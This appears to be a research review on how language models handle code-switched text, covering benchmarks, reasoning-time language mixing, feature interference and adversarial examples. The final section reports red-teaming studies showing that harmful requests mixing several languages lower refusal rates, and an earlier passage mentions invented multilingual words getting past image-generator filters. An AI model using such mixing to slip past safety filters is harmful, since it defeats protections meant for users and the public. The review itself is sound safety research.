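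The effect doesn't always carry over between models. One word made from several languages' words for "butterfly" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, which has its own tokenizer and training data. One of the bird words produced houses in DALL-E mini. Millière suggests that the model may have drawn French-looking buildings because the whole word looks French. Invented names can work the same way, as when *Woldenbüchel* produced scenes resembling a German or Austrian village. *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that made-up words that mix languages can get harmful requests past image generators' safety filters.

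If each piece of *uccoisegeljaros* provides some evidence for "bird", the pieces reinforce each other rather than interfere, much as "December" strengthened the readout of "Christmas" in the toy model trained on Wikipedia. The features for Italian, French, German and Spanish might still conflict inside the text encoder, but a picture of a bird wouldn't show it. The mushrooms are more suggestive of interference, because they could be a false third feature of the kind the toy models predict. But Millière didn't measure whether the vectors for the word's pieces add up to something close to "mushroom", and the differences in tokenizer and training data are a simpler explanation.

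## Does mixing languages make models understand or reason less well?

Replacing some English words with foreign ones usually lowers models' scores on reading and reasoning tests by a few percentage points. Putting English words into text in another language usually doesn't lower scores, and it often raises them when a model is weak in that language. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on how well the model handles the words, though a smaller part may come from the mixing itself. Models that write out their reasoning also mix languages without being told to, and preventing this can lower or raise their accuracy.

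### Foreign words in English and English words in other languages

*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted three standard English tests. In these, models answer questions about short passages, answer multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns with their equivalents in Arabic, German, French or Chinese, keeping the English grammar. They also put English nouns into versions of the tests in those four languages. Eight open models took the tests, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two largest.

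| Model and other language | English only | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | Other language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arabic | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Chinese | 70 | 67 | 66 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, German | 70 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, French | 70 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Arabic | 69 | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Chinese | 69 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
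| Qwen2.5 72B, German | 69 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, French | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

Models score between their English and Arabic results on both kinds of English-Arabic mixture. Arabic nouns seem to hurt and English nouns seem to help mainly because the Arabic nouns are added to English text, where scores start higher, and the English nouns to Arabic text. The same is true of smaller models such as Mistral 7B, which scored 57% in English, 35% in Arabic, and 47–48% on the two mixtures. Text with some unfamiliar words is harder than text with none and easier than text with mostly unfamiliar words, so interference isn't needed to explain these results.

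German and French are harder to explain this way. Qwen2.5 72B scored 68% in French but 65% in English with French nouns. The model evidently handles French nouns well enough when the whole text is French, so something about the mixture probably caused the three-point drop. Llama 3.1 70B dropped one point in the same comparison. These differences are small, and rewriting the questions may have introduced errors. Bilingual judges compared how natural samples from two generators sounded, but did not check whether each question still had the same correct answer.

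On average across the eight models, Arabic nouns lowered scores the most, by about seven points, while French and Chinese nouns each lowered them by about five. The researchers had expected languages more distant from English to do more damage, but Chinese lowered scores about as much as French. Using nouns from four other languages instead of two made little difference. On the academic questions, the models averaged 64% in plain English, 58% with nouns from two other languages, and 57.5% with nouns from four.

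### Grammatical switches and random ones

Bilingual people don't switch languages at random, but the eight models Mohamed and colleagues tested did no better when the mixture followed the grammar of real code-switching. The researchers made a second set of English tests in which about 20% of the words, chosen at random, were foreign. The models averaged 55.5% on these and 54.9% on the versions with foreign nouns, which follow that grammar, compared with 60.5% in English.

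However, the two versions differ in more than grammar. Nouns carry much of a question's meaning, whereas a random selection includes words such as "of" that a reader can often do without. The researchers also didn't replace the same number of words in each version. Replacing nouns may have disrupted the grammar less but obscured more of the meaning, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

Random replacement can also produce sentences that make little sense. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, mixed Romanian news sentences with English, German, French or Italian in four ways. One method translated a random half of the words in a sentence, and the researchers acknowledge that the results were often unnatural in grammar or meaning. The other three translated whole phrases or had a language model write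 the mixed sentence. Human reviewers checked 715 of the sentences from all four methods and kept 391. A low score on machine-made text may therefore partly reflect faulty sentences.

The researchers asked models which of the mixed-language sentences were satire, and scored their answers with equal weight on satirical and factual sentences. Older open models scored 37–55%, while Gemma 4 31B reached 68.1% and GPT-5 mini 69.5%. These scores depend on recognising satire as well as reading mixed text, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from mixing languages.

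### Indian languages in Latin letters

*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar et al., 2026) tested 19 models on English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, all written in Latin letters, as people often type these languages on phones. The seven tasks included arithmetic problems, product reviews and detecting toxic text. Each task had an English version and three levels of mixing, labelled 25%, 50% and 75%. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

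| Model | English | 25% level | 50% level | 75% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.5 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 |

Nearly all the models did worse on mixed text, including Sarvam-30B, a model trained specifically on Indian languages. Most of the loss came at the first level. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell 5.3 points there and only 2.2 more at the highest level.

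One reason is that the levels are closer together than their labels suggest. The researchers report replacing an average of 25%, 29% and 36% of the English words at the three levels. The share also varied widely between tasks. At the 50% level, it was 8% for product reviews and 81% for toxicity. The scores therefore don't show what happens when half the words in a typical sentence come from another language.

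At the first level, the instructions also became mixed and told the model to reply in the same language and script as the input. Some of the loss may therefore come from difficulty writing in a mixed language rather than understanding it. The benchmark has no versions entirely in Hindi or the other Indian languages, so it can't show whether scores on mixed text fall between those for the two languages, as they did with Arabic. The results also need some caution because Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B have identical scores at every level, which is probably a mistake.

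Toxicity detection was one of the two tasks with the lowest scores, and most models got less than half of the examples right. Das and colleagues conclude that models trained on English safety data struggle to detect harm in mixed text. But according to their appendix, they never mixed the toxic text itself, only the instructions, labels and explanations around it. One of their printed examples contradicts this, because the text to classify is an insult that mixes Hindi and English.

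The toxicity scores are averages over the three levels of mixing, with no English score for comparison. Half the items were harmless, so a model that guessed should get about 50%. Scores below 50% suggest that some models answered in the wrong format or declined to answer. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that mixing hides toxic content.

### Mixed questions that are easier to answer

The IndicKLAR study by Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) focuses on the missing comparison with Indian languages on their own. Its benchmark has 2,619 factual questions, such as which continent an organisation is located in. For 11 Indian languages, each question has an English version, a version in the Indian language, and a mixed version that keeps the Indian language's grammar and script but uses English content words in Latin letters.

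Nine open models with up to 14 billion parameters were up to 50 percentage points less accurate on questions in Indian languages than on questions in English. When the questions mixed an Indian language with English, the average gap was only about five points. Adding English words to a Bengali question therefore helped these models retrieve facts that they had learned but couldn't reach from Bengali alone.

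The researchers also checked whether the Latin letters were responsible. Models scored much lower on questions written entirely in the Indian language but spelled in Latin letters than on the mixed ones, so most of the benefit must come from the English words. Tokenisation may also contribute. Across 18 Indian languages, models were less accurate in those the tokeniser split into more pieces, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.72. But the tokeniser tends to split a language into more pieces when the training data contains little of it, so these correlations don't show whether the splitting or the lack of data lowers accuracy.

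The mixed questions had some advantages that everyday bilingual writing may lack. GPT-5.3 produced them from the English originals, so the words that identify the fact were often in English. The solved examples at the start of each prompt came from the English version of the benchmark and may have helped with both English and mixed questions.

### What prompting and fine-tuning recover

Telling a model that the text is mixed can raise its score. Mohamed and colleagues added an instruction that described the model as an expert in code-switched text and named the two languages. Qwen2.5 72B's score on English with foreign nouns rose from 65–66% to 70–72%, slightly above its score on plain English. But the plain English questions had no added instruction, so this doesn't show that mixed text had become easier than plain English.

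The same instruction lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on English with Chinese nouns from 67% to 50%. A short instruction can thus change a model's score by several times as much as mixing languages does, so differences of two or three points may not mean much.

Solved examples improve scores more consistently, but they help about as much in English as in mixed text. When Das and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 three mixed-language examples, its score at the 50% level rose from 61.9% to 68.4%. With English examples, its English score rose from 68.7% to 74.6%, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 6.8 to 6.2 points.

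Mazumder and colleagues instead told models to convert the question into English or a mixed form internally and output only the answer. This improved accuracy for most models, though some of the smallest did worse. Telling models to think in a mixed language was enough for most of the questions they newly got right, and having them convert fully to English added little. The instruction doesn't guarantee that a model converts anything. With it, the correct answer became more likely in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but that could happen without any conversion.

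Fine-tuning has recovered part of the loss. Mohamed and colleagues used about 14,600 examples to train Llama 3.1 8B to combine an English sentence and its translation into a mixed one. The model had lost up to 11 points on mixed text, and the training recovered three or four. This suggests that unfamiliarity with such text is part of the problem. Das and colleagues trained two small Llama models on their benchmark's tasks, and both then matched the expected answer about 86% of the time. But the test and training items came from the same collection, so the score is weak evidence of how well the models handle mixed text in general.

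### Models that mix languages while reasoning

Reasoning models often mix languages in the intermediate steps they write before answering. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025), models given logic puzzles in English or Chinese mostly reasoned in that language. When the puzzles were in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, the models often switched to English or Chinese while reasoning but usually answered in the puzzle's language. Harder puzzles generally led to more mixing.

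Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. When given 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, the model used some English in 77.4% of its answers. When given the same problems in English, it used Chinese in only 0.6%. An ordinary chat model from the same family mixed languages in 8.8% of its answers to the Chinese problems. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, which leaves the model free to reason in any language.

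Only about 4% of the tokens in answers to Chinese problems weren't Chinese, and many switches were for a technical term or a short phrase. In one example, the model used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. That word takes one token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous.

Li and colleagues tested whether the mixing helped by preventing the model from choosing English tokens, apart from mathematical notation. Accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the model did better on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam when it had to stay in Chinese. The researchers think switching to English didn't help there because the model is stronger in Chinese on those problems, which appear mostly in Chinese in the training data.

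The researchers acknowledge that the ban itself may hurt performance. A model about to write "Cauchy" has to find some other way to continue, and a model trained to reason only in Chinese might not have this problem. They also point to DeepSeek-R1, whose performance dropped when its developers rewarded it for keeping to one language during training, a drop that can't be due to excluding tokens.

Wang and colleagues instead controlled which scripts models could reason in. On Hindi puzzles, restricting the reasoning to Latin letters raised accuracy by 44–115%, depending on the model. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one. Also allowing the script of the original question made results worse. For these puzzles, the gain seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well, rather than from combining two.

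*x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for choosing a language. A small Qwen3 model failed on 3–9% of a set of mathematics problems in English but then solved them in another language, though a second attempt in English might also have solved some of them by chance. Training the model to choose a language for each problem raised its average score from 76.6% to 77.7%. The gain was larger, about four points, on questions about food customs around the world.

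If switching itself disrupts a model, reasoning with more switches should reach correct answers less often. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, tested this on about 7,000 reasoning texts from 17 models. They measured switching density as the share of neighbouring word pairs in different languages, and had another model rate the switches for accuracy, based on whether the words had the right meaning in context. Density had no significant relationship with correct answers, but texts with more accurate switches tended to reach correct answers more often.

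Their larger analysis, of 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, was less favorable to switching. Dense switching was associated with wrong answers, though accurate switching and an even balance of languages were still associated with correct ones. Responses with reasoning mainly in English had about 1.9 times the odds of being correct as those with reasoning mainly in the language of the question.

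These are correlations, even though the analysis accounted for differences between models, languages and questions. A model may switch more because its attempt is already failing. Li and colleagues noticed that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, and often failed anyway. The model that rated the switches' accuracy may also have marked down reasoning that was wrong for other reasons.

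The fine-tuning results fit the view that vocabulary matters more than switching. Lin and Jurgens found that training models to translate sentences into English made their switching more accurate and raised their scores by 2.3 points in four languages with little training data. Training on examples of mixed-language reasoning barely changed their switching.

### Why does adding English rarely hurt?

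When Mohamed and colleagues added English nouns to text in another language, the score fell in only one of 32 comparisons, by about one point. This suggests that the presence of two languages doesn't by itself do the damage, since it would then do so whichever language was the main one. In the toy models, the overlap between two feature directions is the same both ways, so English words in a French sentence should cause as much interference as French words in an English one.

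Interference may still occur when mixing languages raises a model's score, because the gain from more familiar words could outweigh it. Llama 3.1 70B gained five points from English nouns in Arabic text. The more familiar words might have added seven points while interference removed two. The scores fit equally well with a five-point gain from familiarity and no interference, so they are not evidence of interference.

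German and French give a clearer test, because the largest models know them almost as well as English. German and French nouns lower scores by three or four points in English text, but English nouns don't lower scores in German or French text. Familiarity should matter little here, and interference should lower scores in both directions, so neither familiarity nor an equal effect of mixing explains the difference.

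Interference might still affect the two languages unequally. When two features have opposing directions, the weaker one can disappear from the readout. If the French feature disappears on a French noun in an English sentence, the model may treat the noun as English. Losing the English feature on an English noun in a French sentence may do little harm if the model tends to treat words as English anyway, as Llama 3.1 often did with words that two languages share.

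On this account, French nouns should lower scores more than Chinese nouns, which no model could mistake for English. The two largest models' scores fell by the same amount with both, even though the models are better at French, which should have made the drop smaller for French nouns. This slightly supports the account, but the differences are only a point or two, and the scores are rounded.

A better experiment would mix two languages other than English that the model knows equally well, such as French and German. A researcher could put nouns from each language into text in the other and have people check that the correct answers stay the same. If both mixtures scored clearly below both single languages, English could not explain the drop. Scarce training data for such mixtures still could, so the researcher would also need to check whether the drop is larger where the languages' feature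 directions are more strongly opposed.

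## Does interference between features cause these errors?

Interference may contribute to some of these errors, but researchers have not shown that it makes language models fail on mixed text. The overlap between a fact's direction and a language's directions modestly predicts which facts a model will fail to recall in that language. In speech models, one language clearly disrupts another in the same recording, though apparently because the model estimates a single language from the whole recording. In one study, mixing English into Hindi questions made almost no difference.

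### Predicting failures from overlap

If interference causes errors, a researcher should be able to measure the directions first and then predict which combinations will fail. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, did this for factual questions in ten languages. To complete "la capital de España es", they reason, a model has to combine a fact with a language. They estimate a set of directions for the two and calculate a compositional interference score:

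CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, where the sum runs over every other direction j

Here n is the number of directions, and cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the overlap between directions aᵢ and aⱼ when both are scaled to length 1. The formula adds up each direction's overlaps with the others, ignoring minus signs, and keeps the largest total.

To estimate the fact direction, the researchers give the model the English version, "the capital of Spain is", and record its activation vector. They then subtract the average vector for similar prompts, which leaves what is particular to this fact. To estimate the language subspace, they run the model on 1,200 passages of Spanish web text and take the span of the perpendicular directions that together account for 99% of the variation in its activations.

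Since the language directions don't overlap with each other, the score is roughly the fact's average overlap with them. With only two directions, and overlaps of 0.3 and −0.2, the score would be (0.3 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.17. Computing the score doesn't require giving the model the Spanish question.

Lu and colleagues focused on questions whose parts the model could already handle, so that failures would come from combining those parts. In each language, they ranked the facts from highest to lowest overlap and measured how well this ranking put the failures first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the failure rate. The table shows the random score, followed by the score for the ranking by overlap.

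| Language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.35 |
| French | 0.35 → 0.49 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Japanese | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
| Korean | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.42 → 0.55 |
| Chinese | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Overlap beat a random ranking in all ten languages for Llama 3.2 3B and in all but Chinese for Qwen2.5 14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts directly in Chinese instead of starting from a representation it shares with English. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits with the overlap score working for Chinese in both Llama models they tried.

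The predictions are better than chance but not strong. For individual facts in Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between the score and a correct answer ranged from −0.29 in Dutch to −0.08 in Chinese, so overlap accounts for at most about 8% of the variation. Overlap also doesn't explain why some languages are harder than others. When the researchers pooled the languages and compared topics such as national capitals, the correlation was weakly negative.

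A second task used questions that require two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers scored each question by the overlap between the directions for its two single-step questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between this score and accuracy was −0.21 for individual questions. When the questions were grouped by score, the correlation with average accuracy was −0.855. This looks much stronger than the first task's result, but averaging removes most of the variation between questions. Without the step that subtracts the average for similar prompts, the correlation for individual questions was +0.18, because different kinds of question differ in both typical score and difficulty.

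To test whether the score simply identifies rare combinations, Lu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on commands such as "jump twice", where they could count everything in the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, overlap correlated more strongly with correct answers than either word frequency or co-occurrence did. They also trained 75 models on identical data with different random starting points. If the data alone determined which commands were hard, every model's ranking of the commands would predict a given model's failures equally well. On average, a model's own ranking placed 42nd of 75 at predicting its failures, counting from the worst, which is slightly better than the 38th place expected by chance.

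The researchers couldn't make this check for the language models because they couldn't count the training data. A fact about an obscure author might have an unusual direction and also be hard to recall in Korean, without one causing the other. The language subspace is also broad, since directions that account for 99% of the variation in Spanish text must capture much of its subject matter as well as its language. The researchers also didn't test whether reducing the overlap improved the answers.

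The experiment also doesn't show what happens in code-switched text, because every prompt was in one language. The score measures overlap between the features for a fact and a language, which constantly occur together. Huang and Hahn's account of exclusive groups suggests that training should keep such features apart, so an overlap between them means that training failed to separate them. But there is little reason for training to keep French and Korean apart. The sign of the overlap would also matter for two languages, and the score ignores it.

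### Two languages in one recording

The experiment closest to code-switching uses speech. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) tested two models that transcribe speech as phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish words, and one that produces speech from phonemes. They looked at phonemes found in only one of a recording's two languages. In one French-English sentence, a model transcribed the *r* of the English word "right" as a French *r*.

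One of the transcription models, PhoneticXeus, kept about 65% of these phonemes when it transcribed each language separately and 14% when it transcribed both together, counting whichever language it did worse on. Across the three models and two sets of recordings, the loss was 32–79%. The loss was much smaller for phonemes that both languages share, so the recordings weren't just harder in general. In one set, the researchers spliced a second clip onto the first, either in the same language or in another, and compared the results. This rules out the splice and the length as causes.

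To look for the cause inside the models, they then calculated the average activations for each of 16 languages. These averages differ along 15 dimensions. In recordings of a single language, they replaced the activations along these dimensions with another language's average and left the rest alone. The transcription models lost 86–88% of the phonemes unique to the original language that they had previously kept. Changing 15 random dimensions by the same amount had little effect.

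The researchers also reduced the transcription models' loss of accuracy by recalculating the language part of the activations from two-second windows, so that each stretch of speech got its own estimate of the language. This removed 58% of the loss in PhoneticXeus and 36% in the other model, and barely changed their error rates on single-language speech.

This is strong evidence that two languages can conflict inside a model, but Yanuka and colleagues use "interference" to mean the loss of phonemes, regardless of the geometry that causes it. They didn't measure how much the model's directions for different languages overlap. A model that blends information from a whole recording into one estimate could make the same mistakes even if its directions for the two languages were perpendicular.

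The two transcription models had also trained only on monolingual recordings, so they had no examples from which to learn that the language might change partway through. Here, the shortage of mixed-language data probably led to the conflict between languages, although the two are usually rival explanations.

Text models may have less of this problem. Yanuka and colleagues point out that a single sound carries little information about its language, so a speech model has to rely on context. A written word is often enough to identify its language, unless it is a homograph such as *room*.

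### Evidence from adversarial examples

Adversarial examples offer another argument for interference. These are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, usually images with changes too small for a person to notice. If many features overlap with a target feature, an attacker can activate each of them a little, and their effects on the target add up. Shi and colleagues report that in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

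Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this to toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training, which trains models on attacked inputs to make them harder to attack, also reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues caution that nobody has ruled out other reasons for the better reconstruction. They also describe a study by Bereska and others in which a different measure of the number of features sometimes rose as models became more robust.

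Stevinson and colleagues predicted the attacks themselves. In their synthetic task, a network compresses its inputs into a few dimensions and then picks a class. The most efficient small change for moving an input from class j to class k is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where the columns of W are the directions of the inputs and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. In other words, the attacker should change each input in proportion to how far its direction points towards k and away from j. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97 with this prediction.

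The formula would apply to a network of this kind even without superposition, so the match alone doesn't show that superposition makes the network vulnerable. A control experiment is better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers with ten classes, the predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create this vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

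Adversarial training may reduce superposition because it makes a model drop weak features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy models on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. With adversarial training, the models dropped all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four levels of sparsity. With ordinary training, they kept every feature at the two sparsest levels. The design makes this result likely because the strong features were 30 times larger. Leaving out a weak feature therefore adds only 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a strong one, and a small attack can easily overwhelm a weak feature.

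Even if superposition explains adversarial examples, those examples are weak evidence about natural sentences. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An attacker who changes each of the 100 by 0.01, in whichever direction is harmful, shifts the target's readout by 0.1. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically shift it by only about 0.01. Most of the damage comes from choosing the direction of each change, and bilingual writers don't choose their words that way.

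A Korean word in a French sentence strongly activates one extra language feature, and the harm depends on how much that feature overlaps with the French one. An attack can succeed without any single large overlap, so its success is poor evidence about how much these two features overlap.

A model could resist small adversarial attacks and still be bad at handling a real mixture of features. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, vulnerability to attacks dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs, and Elimadi found that adversarial training favours features in nearly opposite directions. But features stored this way cancel out when both are strongly active.

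Research on ordinary images addresses the question more directly, but the evidence so far is weak. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) tested the image encoder of a CLIP model on simple coloured shapes. Pairs of features that activated the same neurons tended to be closer together in the model's output and easier to confuse, though the paper describes the correlation as weak. Neurons can also respond to several features whose directions are perpendicular, so shared neurons don't show that the features interfere.

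### Hindi with and without English

If mixing languages disrupted a model's internal representations, it should make answers less accurate and make it harder to tell from the activations whether an answer is right. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested both predictions with Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Singh asked three models questions about passages, and made the Hinglish versions by replacing Hindi content words with English ones, aiming for 40%. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer.

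| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

All three models did far worse in Hinglish than in English, but they did just as badly in Hindi. Without the Hindi results, the drop would have looked like an effect of mixing the two languages.

Llama is the most useful comparison, because the other two models did so badly in Hindi that mixing could hardly have made their scores worse. Even Llama's scores don't completely rule out interference, since the more familiar English words could have offset it.

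The size of the gap between English and Hindi is less certain. The Hindi test had 2,242 questions and the English test had 1,190, because Singh took some of the Hindi questions from a second dataset. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong, since an answer in English would share no words with a Hindi reference answer. These problems matter less for the comparison between Hindi and Hinglish, which uses the same underlying questions.

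Singh also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations, to separate faithful answers from unfaithful ones. He trained them on English or Hindi and tested them on Hinglish. They scored between 0.88 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, mostly within 0.05 of probes trained on Hinglish. Probes trained on Hindi did better than those trained on English in every comparison, probably because the Hinglish questions kept the Hindi grammar and many of the Hindi words.

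The probes suggest that mixing languages leaves some information in the activations intact, but some of the scores are uncertain because few answers were faithful (only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 answers in Hindi). The result also doesn't show whether the Hindi and English features interfere with each other. Answers in any language can be truthful, so it would be useful for a model to represent truthfulness in a way that a change of language doesn't disturb.

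### Ruling out other causes

An experiment on interference has to rule out other explanations for errors on mixed text. The table shows what the three main studies in this section did.

| | Lu and colleagues | Yanuka and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages in one input | No | Yes, in speech | Yes |
| Control for weak knowledge of a language | Compared facts within one language | Tested each language alone | Asked the same questions in Hindi |
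| Control for too little mixed training data | Not needed | None | None |
| Control for tokenisation or script | Only differences between languages | Not needed | None |
| Measured overlap | Yes, between a fact and a language | No | No |
| Changed the activations | No | Yes | No |

**Weak knowledge of a language** is the easiest cause to check, because researchers can compare a model's performance on the mixture with its performance on each language alone. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of English-Yoruba speech, transcription errors peaked at switches into Yoruba and became more common as the share of Yoruba rose. This points to weak knowledge of Yoruba, since interference between features should cause errors at switches into either language.

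However, switching itself can also lead to errors. *CoSE-E* (2026) statistically separated the effect of the number of switches in a recording from the effects of its length and the balance of the two languages. The balance didn't predict whether a transcript contained an error. Each extra switch raised the odds of an error in six of seven models for French and English, but the effect was inconsistent in other language pairs.

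**Too little mixed training text** is harder to rule out. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026) surveys 1,451 papers and names the scarcity of mixed data as a core reason for errors. Few of those papers test how training on mixed data affects a model's ability in each language alone. A test of interference would also have to measure the two languages' directions before and after such training. If errors fall because the model has moved the directions apart, interference is a good explanation, but if the directions haven't moved, the model has probably just become more familiar with mixed text.

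**Tokenisation and script** often change with the language. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting messages by topic, a tokeniser built for English needed twice as many tokens on average as a multilingual one, and 3.1 times as many for Tamil. The benchmark's mixed messages are almost entirely in Latin letters, even those containing Hindi and Arabic, so failures on them may come from the script.

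Researchers can control for script by asking the same mixed question in both scripts. The dataset in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) makes this possible for several language pairs. The effect of script may vary by language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 for Russian and 0.42 for Hindi, both in Latin letters, on a measure of similarity in meaning.

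Even with all these controls, a hidden common cause could explain a correlation between overlap and errors, so researchers also need to change the activations. Yanuka and colleagues compared their change with two others, one along random dimensions and one towards a third language. The random change did little, and the change towards the third language produced almost none of the phonemes found only in the second language. For code-switched text, researchers could do the equivalent by removing the part of the French readout that comes from the Korean feature and checking whether the model's answers improve more than after a random change of the same size.

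## Do models refuse harmful requests less often when the request mixes languages, and why?

Models usually refuse harmful requests less often when the request mixes languages than when it is in English. Much of the difference comes from the other languages rather than the mixing, because many models also refuse less often when a request is entirely in Korean or Javanese. Tests with spoken requests suggest that mixing two languages other than English reduces refusals further. The most likely cause is that safety training covers English better than other languages and mixtures, so a model can understand a request without recognising that it is harmful. None of the experiments below tests whether interference between language features contributes.

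### An early benchmark of mixed requests

In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) introduced a benchmark of harmful requests in mixed languages. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They took 315 harmful requests that people had translated from English into nine other languages, and used GPT-4o to combine the versions of each request into one. Each mixed request contained about eight languages on average, and English made up about a fifth of the tokens. Hardly anyone writes this way, so the benchmark is a stress test and doesn't represent ordinary bilingual writing.

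GPT-4o also graded the answers, scoring unsafe content, refusal phrases and comprehension separately. The table shows the percentage of answers with unsafe content.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
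| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 21.8 | 30.2 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 37.2 | 43.2 |

GPT-4o's rate was 13.7% in English, 21.0% in Javanese and 26.0% in mixed text, so about 60% of the rise from English to mixed text occurs without any mixing. That share is 71–79% for Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo was much worse on mixed text than in Javanese.

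Mixing languages may still have an effect of its own. Five of the six models gave more unsafe answers to mixed requests than to Javanese ones, even though the mixed requests also contained English and other languages with plenty of training data. However, the table covers only four of the ten languages, and models may give more unsafe answers to requests in Bengali or Swahili than to those in Javanese.

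Yoo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on every combination of two, four, six, eight or ten of the languages. Unsafe answers became more common as the number of languages rose, and when the mixture included languages with less training data. The first effect is better evidence that mixing itself matters, because with every combination tested, larger mixtures should not have contained a greater share of those languages on average.

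Claude 3 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of mixed requests, a lower rate than for requests in Chinese, Korean or Javanese. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude's training included the original requests, most of which came from a dataset by its developer, Anthropic. That could explain the low rate in English, and perhaps also the low rate in mixed text, if the English fragments were enough for the model to recognise a request.

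Refusals fell more than unsafe answers rose. GPT-4o used a refusal phrase in 99% of its answers to English requests and 54% of its answers to mixed ones, while its comprehension score fell from 89% to 67%. Many answers neither refused nor helped, so a lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean more harmful help. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, only translated a few words of one request.

The grader may also have marked some proper refusals as unsafe. If 99% of GPT-4o's English answers contained a refusal and 13.7% were graded unsafe, at least 12% must have counted as both. An answer can refuse and then give harmful details anyway, but 12% seems high for English requests.

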